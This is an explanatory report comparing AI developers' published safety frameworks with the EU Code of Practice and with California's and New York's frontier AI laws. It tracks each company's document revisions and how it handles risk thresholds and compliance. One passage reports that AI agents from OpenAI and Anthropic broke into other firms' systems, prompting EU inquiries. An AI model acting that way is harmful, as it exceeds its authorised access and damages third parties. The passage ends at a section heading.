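# How far AI companies' safety frameworks have converged on the EU Code of Practice

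## Company safety frameworks, the EU Code and the state laws

A frontier safety framework is a published document describing how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. In July 2025 the European Union issued a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") lists what a framework should contain. California and New York have since enacted laws requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

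Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors have only partly rewritten their frameworks in the Code's structure and vocabulary, and only partly moved to a single framework each for the EU, California and New York. Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a compliance framework, written to meet legal duties, but each also keeps a voluntary safety policy that it may change. OpenAI has also publicly explained how its safety work lines up with the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

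### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

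Most of the twelve work in roughly the same way. The developer picks a capability that could do great harm, describes the level at which it becomes dangerous, tests its models against that level, and says in advance what safeguards it will put in place if a model reaches it. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches one threshold, "High", if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it commits to safeguards while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans a release.

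The similarities between the frameworks have limits. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. NVIDIA and Cohere focused more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks. Every framework began as a voluntary commitment that the company could rewrite. Anthropic revised its policy several times in the first two years, in one case to clarify which attackers its security standard was meant to stop.

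### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, made part of this practice a legal requirement. It covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on developers of those "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that arises from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure this risk directly, lawmakers used training computation as a proxy. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary arithmetic steps. Kodama and Chen note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, that the safety duties bind every company with such a model on the EU market unless the European AI Office, the Commission's enforcement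 body for these rules, grants it a waiver.

Article 55 of the Act imposes four duties, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025). Developers must evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against digital and physical intrusion. CSET points out that these duties are vague. A company told to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" can't tell from the Act which tests to run, how much risk is too much, or who inside the company should decide.

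It is also unclear how many companies the threshold will cover. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the independent experts who chaired the drafting say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that training runs keep growing and that, by some estimates, hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They say the Commission should raise the threshold or find a better one. If the threshold stays fixed, requirements written for the leading companies will soon apply to many others.

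### What the Code contains

The Code is the Commission's answer to the vagueness. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with several rounds of comment from developers, civil society and other experts, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. In that chapter a signatory makes ten commitments:

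1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, put it into practice, keep it up to date and send it to the AI Office.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model by a structured process, and write scenarios of how they could come about.
3. Analyse each of those risks through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of likelihood and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and decide whether a model meets them before going further with it.
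5. Build in safety mitigations over the model's whole life, such as filtering, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages.
6. Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release, and update it as the risks change.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, with adequate resources and protection for whistleblowers.
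9. Track, document and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records for at least ten years, and publish summaries of the framework and the Model Reports where reducing risk calls for it.

The second to fifth commitments form a loop, with the sixth applying alongside the fifth. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory identifies its risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Between these full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

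A company has one framework, which describes its general method and says what level of risk it accepts. It also writes a Model Report for each model, to show that it followed the method and to justify its finding that the model's risks were acceptable. The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It then reviews the framework at least once a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must give the AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of each confirmation.

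The public gets much less, and CSET criticises the chapter for this. Signatories need to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than models already on the EU market, and even then only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore comply fully with the Code while outsiders saw almost nothing of the document that proves its compliance. Anyone who wants to compare frameworks has to use what companies publish for other reasons.

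Convergence is also hard to test because the borrowing went both ways. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". The claim is self-serving, but the dates support it. Company policies already included capability thresholds, evaluations and safeguards tied to thresholds before the drafting began. Risk tiers in a company's 2026 framework therefore don't, by themselves, show that the company moved towards the Code. Evidence of such a move has to be something the framework lacked before July 2025 and has gained since.

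CSET judged that the risk management in the Code's Safety and Security chapter went well beyond industry practice in mid-2025. It cited assessments of the leading companies which found that hardly any had defined what level of risk they would accept. The drafters adopted the kind of framework that companies had invented, but asked companies to include more in it than they had so far written down.

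### Who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and it changes how a developer proves that it obeys the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. CSET describes the benefit more strongly, as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that whoever follows the Code follows the Act. The Commission's page calls the Code only an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, so a signatory still has something to demonstrate. When the Commission confirmed the Code's status, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

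By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other thirteen are WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Aleph Alpha and AI Studio Delta. Most of these companies have little bearing on frontier safety. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company can sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it neither builds nor plans to build a model with systemic risk. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how many developers the chapter constrains.

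xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a choice that it made public on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). For transparency and copyright it has to satisfy the Commission by other means. For a comparison of safety frameworks, though, xAI stands exactly where the full signatories stand.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, but the AI Act's duties apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, a provider outside the Code should explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. According to the guidelines, such a provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less of what it does. So even a company that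 rejects the Code may have to describe its measures in the Code's terms when the AI Office asks.

Seven of the twelve companies with published frameworks on METR's list have signed the chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five, G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. If the signatories' frameworks have changed since 2025 in ways that the other five companies' frameworks have not, the Code is a more likely cause than an industry-wide trend.

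### From duties to enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and every model released since then has had to meet them. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, and the AI Office worked with companies informally during that time.

That year ended on 2 August 2026. The rules for general-purpose models kept their date, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), although EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the AI Act in a package called the AI Omnibus. The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, a separate category, with some rules now starting in December 2027 and others in August 2028. The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide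 turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with an additional set for providers of models with systemic risk on their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative until August, but that the AI Office now assumes in its requests that a company has its documents ready and has either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers, but did not say which companies had received the requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

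OpenAI and Anthropic are the two known recipients of later questions. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies after their AI agents had broken into other firms' systems. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such cases. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices.

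In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urge the EU to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. This objection applies especially to safety frameworks, because a company can write one in the Code's language without anyone outside the company checking that its staff follow it.

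### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds can therefore be subject to the EU's safety duties but not California's. Only "large" developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a "frontier AI framework" on their websites. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights (the model's learned numbers). Catastrophic risk, the state laws' counterpart to systemic risk, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from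 a single incident.

SB 53 also makes a company's published framework binding. A large developer that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they include, and they might well prefer to keep their ambitions in a separate voluntary policy, where falling short has few consequences.

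New York's legislature passed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. It covered any developer with a frontier model and more than $100 million in total spending on the computing power to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had reportedly agreed to change it in the new year, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted at the time. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate has published, repeals the original article of the General Business Law and replaces it with a new one. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), dates from 3 April 2026 and carries the note "Effective January 1, 2027", so as of December 2026 the law is final but not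 yet in force.

The rewrite brought New York's law close to California's. It dropped the spending test and now defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must publish a frontier AI safety framework and register with the state, while all frontier developers must publish transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents. The insurance publisher IRMI says the law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That condition probably excludes few widely used chatbots, if any.

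New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The article lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register, though the statute itself doesn't name any companies. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which starts in 2027 as well. It is the third state to do so, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

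## What each company has published since the Code

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a compliance framework separate from their voluntary safety policy, while Google DeepMind has kept to one document. SB 53 allows either approach. It requires only a published framework with certain contents, so a company could add whatever is missing to its existing policy.

The choice matters most in California, where the published framework is binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. That uncertainty gives companies good reason to tell the state exactly which of their documents is the framework.

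| Company | Document | Version or date | Legal purpose the company gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Voluntary policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | California framework, and public summary of the EU framework |
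| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Voluntary policy |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None stated |

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI systems that sabotage human work or escape control. It also covers the tiers Anthropic uses to rate its models' capabilities, how it protects model weights and how it responds to safety incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and in the system cards it releases with new models.

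Anthropic planned to use the compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and to keep the RSP voluntary. The RSP would reflect what Anthropic believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

Anthropic didn't list the other requirements. They probably include the Code's, since Anthropic signed it and so must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework. But Anthropic doesn't mention the Code in the announcement or in the description of the framework on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices.

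Two things suggest that Anthropic's framework is also meant to meet the EU rules. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, interprets Anthropic's and OpenAI's new frameworks as intended to meet both SB 53 and the EU rules. Also, when Anthropic described the framework in July 2026, it included harmful manipulation, a risk it had not mentioned in the December announcement. The Code tells signatories to assess harmful manipulation, but California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. Anthropic may have added the risk in the meantime or merely left it out of an announcement about California, but either way the Code gave it a reason to cover manipulation that SB 53 did not.

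### The Responsible Scaling Policy after February 2026

Two months after separating the documents, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary one. Earlier versions defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each with a set of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

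That commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. Many readers still took the commitment to pause as a firm promise, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

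Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, dropped the implied promise. The company mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A further argument, which Williams and Freund also report, is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

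Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous use, controls on who gets exemptions from that screening, and security for model weights. For models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly Level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND, enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. It doesn't promise to reach that level alone, but in an appendix it commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

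The rewrite also introduced two kinds of publication. Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its public models, and from internal ones if they add significant risk, and explains why it is going ahead. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an internal method that could find as many jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

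Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, it clarified how it would recognise a dramatic acceleration of AI research and stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, new powers over the outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. By version 3.4, Anthropic had also written into the policy itself that the RSP may serve some regulatory requirements, but that the company will respond in separate documents where the law requires more or something different.

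Williams and Freund disliked the February rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like Risk Reports in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, as before. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards.

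### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements, and named both the California law and the EU Code.

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework for the purposes of SB 53 and, for the EU, as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework. The public can therefore read the whole framework that binds OpenAI under California law, but only a summary of the EU one. Outsiders can't tell how much more OpenAI has promised in the full EU text.

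OpenAI also says that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI's lawyers run the process for updating the framework. Material changes go to the Irish board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI promises to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. In the framework, OpenAI cites the California and EU rules as examples of frontier AI laws but doesn't mention New York's RAISE Act.

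OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document, and calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its reasons for the separation are practical. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on a legal threshold of training computation, so OpenAI can apply it to a dangerous model that falls outside SB 53 and the AI Act. OpenAI also wants to be free to revise it as the science of managing severe risks develops.

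The documents overlap a good deal in substance. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework is the same test as the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework also refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. If OpenAI departed from that appendix, California might argue that it had broken its binding framework, and OpenAI might answer that the appendix was voluntary.

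### Google DeepMind's single framework

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice since the Code came out. It published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation and a fuller account of risk assessment, including explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. It also extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

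The timing suggests that the Code had some influence. It asks signatories to assess manipulation and to decide explicitly whether risks are acceptable, and Google added both within weeks of signing. But Flynn and her colleagues don't mention the Code or any law. They credit work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving practice in the field, and they present the manipulation threshold as a result of Google's own research. The Code, the factors they cite, or both could explain the changes.

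Version 3.1, from April 2026, looks more like a document for a regulator. Google organized its method into five steps that end in a decision on whether to accept the risk, and added a section on governance and a glossary. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger safeguards when a model could do significant but not yet severe harm, and raised the security it recommends for models that people could misuse. The GovAI post on version 3.1 finds that the clearer process makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. The post also notes that the text now refers to "Google", where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". Google is the company that signed the Code, so the change would suit a legal document, though it could equally be house style.

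Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) does not name any law that the framework should satisfy. Its first footnote cites the wider discussion that the framework draws on, with links to British government guidance, METR's work on safety policies, reports from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. One link goes to Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework for SB 53, a Californian law, but the framework does not cite the EU Code, which Google has signed.

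It's harder to say whether Google has only one framework. The GovAI author writes that Google "doesn't appear" to have introduced a separate compliance document, and criticises its governance section for not saying who is responsible for which decisions or who can block a release. The Code requires signatories to assign such responsibilities, so Google may well have given the AI Office a fuller text. In that case, it too has two documents but has published only one.

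### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Meta

In its December 2025 list of published policies, METR gave one framework each for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta, and none for Mistral. The list shows how little the Code had influenced the companies' public texts after its first five months. It can't show whether these companies chose one document or two once California required a framework, because SB 53 was not yet in force.

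Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework shares only its name with OpenAI's later compliance framework. Microsoft first published its own framework in February 2025 as a voluntary policy, following the commitments companies had made in Seoul. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework the same month for the same reason. Both companies later signed the Code, but its final text came out five months after these frameworks, so neither original version could have been a response to it.

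xAI is a more revealing case, because its framework came after the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, about three weeks after the company announced that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. The institute could find no oversight body in it. On this point xAI's public text fell short of what it had just agreed to do, though it may have filled the gap in the version for the AI Office.

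Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the latest at that time, is dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the Code. That was too soon for a considered response to the final text, although drafts had circulated for months. Under the framework, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, order more tests or halt the release, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear who would be on that team. Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it does not have to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework.

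The French developer Mistral was among the first to back the Code, and it committed to signing before Anthropic did, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Mistral was not on METR's list five months later, but this doesn't prove that it broke any rule, since a signatory can meet the Code without publishing its framework.

### The argument over separate documents

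Anthropic and OpenAI give similar reasons for the separation. A law sets minimum requirements and defines its terms for legal purposes, while a company may want to prepare for other dangers or try methods that no law mentions. For example, Anthropic's RSP uses "catastrophic risk" for harms as extreme as threats to human existence, a much higher threshold than the 50 deaths or injuries in SB 53. Using both meanings in one document would confuse readers.

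Liability under SB 53 is another likely motive, although neither company mentions it when announcing its framework. A developer with only one document might delete its more ambitious promises to protect itself, and the public would lose them.

The GovAI researchers think Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need to separate the documents, and the post on version 3.1 tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to do the same. Separate documents make it harder to find out what Anthropic has promised, because readers now have to read both, work out where they differ, and remember which one a regulator can enforce.

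Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP in February 2026 is a good test of both positions because it came so soon after the separation. The new policy goes beyond the law in some ways. For example, it has Anthropic publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, which neither SB 53 nor the Code requires. The Risk Reports add less to the legal requirements than they seem to. Williams and Freund observe that the reports' contents look broadly consistent with what companies already have to report under SB 53 and the Code, so Anthropic's main addition is to publish this information rather than only send it to the authorities.

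The policy also requires less than the law in places. In the February rewrite, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the RSP, along with its references to cyber operations, and gave no explanation. Its compliance framework still covered all of these risks in July. On cyberattacks, the RSP therefore requires less of Anthropic than the compliance framework does, and a reader who knows only the RSP will misunderstand the company's duties. Keeping the two documents separate didn't weaken the legal protection, but it wasn't necessary for that protection either, because the Code would have required Anthropic to keep those risks in a single framework too.

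The pause is a harder case. The Code doesn't let a signatory go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Under the new RSP, Anthropic could report that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the Code is about the risk from one company's model, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic writing that in a framework for the AI Office. A separate policy lets it be frank about what it would do under competitive pressure, which is the best argument for having one.

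The separation also made it easier for Anthropic to back down from a commitment. In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their safety commitments. Two months later it withdrew the implied commitment to pause from the document it had just placed outside the law. It did so openly and at length, though it had no obligation to explain the change to any regulator. SB 53 would have allowed it to amend a binding framework too, as long as it published a justification.

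Google includes much the same reservation about competitors in its only public framework, which suggests that such worries don't require a second document. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. When it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can already do. If a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already available, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk, so its standard loosens when competitors are careless.

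OpenAI keeps two documents but puts its most important promise in the enforceable one, its compliance framework. There it commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. California could fine OpenAI for breaking this promise, which it could not do for breaking a purely voluntary commitment to pause. A regulator would have difficulty proving the breach, though, because OpenAI itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

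## The structure of the frameworks before and after the Code

A company's framework can resemble the Code in three ways. It can have the same parts, such as risk tiers or a section on who is responsible. It can use the same words for those parts. Or it can commit the company to the same actions under the same conditions.

OpenAI's compliance framework labels one level of biological and chemical weapons risk "Tier 2", which is closer to the Code's wording than the "High" label in its older Preparedness Framework, but the test is the same. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 already made acceptable risk a condition of deployment, two months before the final Code made it the central test.

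A resemblance also doesn't show whether the company adopted something from the Code or the drafters codified what the company already did. Dates help somewhat, but developers had seen several drafts before July 2025. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) had a predecessor based on the third draft. Wording is often a better clue. Many people would think of deciding whether a risk is acceptable before releasing a model, but two competitors are unlikely to use the same odd phrase by chance.

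### What the Code requires of a framework

The Code's first commitment deals with the framework itself, in four measures: creating it (1.1), implementing it (1.2), updating it (1.3) and notifying the AI Office of it (1.4). Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the text on an unofficial website; Zacherl was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting. Under Measure 1.1, a framework must describe at a high level how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, including steps that it only plans to take. It must also contain:

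- the trigger points at which the company will run lighter tests on a model, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for accepting a risk, including the risk tiers, again with reasons;
- the safety and security measures that the company would need once a model reached each tier;
- for each risk with tiers, an estimate of when the company expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
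- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, apart from independent evaluations;
- who is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks;
- how the company will update the framework and confirm the new version.

The fourth item is a company's forecast of its own progress towards more dangerous models. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on estimates it produces with other developers. But it has to state its assumptions and how uncertain the forecast is.

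Measure 1.2 requires the company to do all this continuously. It must run the lighter tests at trigger points, which it can set by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other things. These tests can be automated and needn't meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The company must also monitor the model after release and take account of any serious incidents.

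Measure 1.3 covers the yearly review of the framework. In METR's example, the developer also reviews its framework sooner if a change could undermine the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. These are separate questions, since a company could faithfully follow a framework that has become too weak. Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the framework to the AI Office.

The whole framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who should decide, or how to judge between competing claims. OpenAI uses the Code's term in committing to keep its compliance framework state-of-the-art, but until somebody answers those questions, it's hard to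 say what this commitment requires.

### What companies already had in 2025

Companies' frameworks already covered much of this list. Most had capability thresholds, which correspond to the Code's risk tiers, and conditions for halting, which are one way to decide not to proceed. METR also found sections on the security of model weights, the subject of the Code's sixth commitment, in eleven of the twelve frameworks it counted in December 2025.

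In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a more direct comparison, using tables that set the Code's measures beside the matching passages from company frameworks. The tables cover eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute found no public framework for the last three, which are all Chinese. None of the three has signed the Code. Meta has not signed it either, but it has published a framework.

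The tables work best as a baseline for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the institute used versions of their policies that predate the Code, from May 2025 for Anthropic and April 2025 for OpenAI. The versions it used for Meta, xAI and Google all came out after the Code.

Risk modelling predates the Code. Measure 3.3 tells signatories to model each systemic risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, starting from scenarios they have already written. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic's policy already had a version of this. Anthropic first mapped who might cause a catastrophe, by what route and with what harm, to judge whether a model was approaching a dangerous capability. It then mapped how an adversary could misuse the model once deployed, and included security safeguards in the same exercise.

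The Code's requirements for safety mitigations throughout a model's life and for adequate cybersecurity also resemble what companies had promised since 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares company texts with both requirements.

The precedents are weaker for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), calls for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for every systemic risk a company identifies. Many companies had capability thresholds, which mark the point where a model becomes dangerous without safeguards. These thresholds don't set how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place, and CSET found that hardly any leading company had defined that level.

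Internal responsibility was another gap. The Code asks companies to assign roles for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the risk management system works. The Future of Life Institute found gaps in this area at both xAI and Meta. Some other measures could not have had a full precedent, because no company was sending reports to the AI Office before the law required it.

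Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also compared several companies' public frameworks with the Code's safety and security measures in 2025. They found a great deal of alignment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. This seems to conflict with CSET's judgement that the Code went well beyond industry practice. Both could be right if the Oxford researchers mostly checked whether the frameworks had counterparts to the Code's parts, while CSET considered how much the companies had committed to do. Researchers who look for a counterpart to each of the Code's measures in a company's framework will tend to find one, because even a vague sentence about who approves a release can count.

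OpenAI had not yet written a compliance framework in 2025, so the alignment the Oxford researchers found at OpenAI cannot be a result of one. This makes a strong case that the Code codified existing practice as far as the parts of the frameworks are concerned.

### A template for both the EU and California

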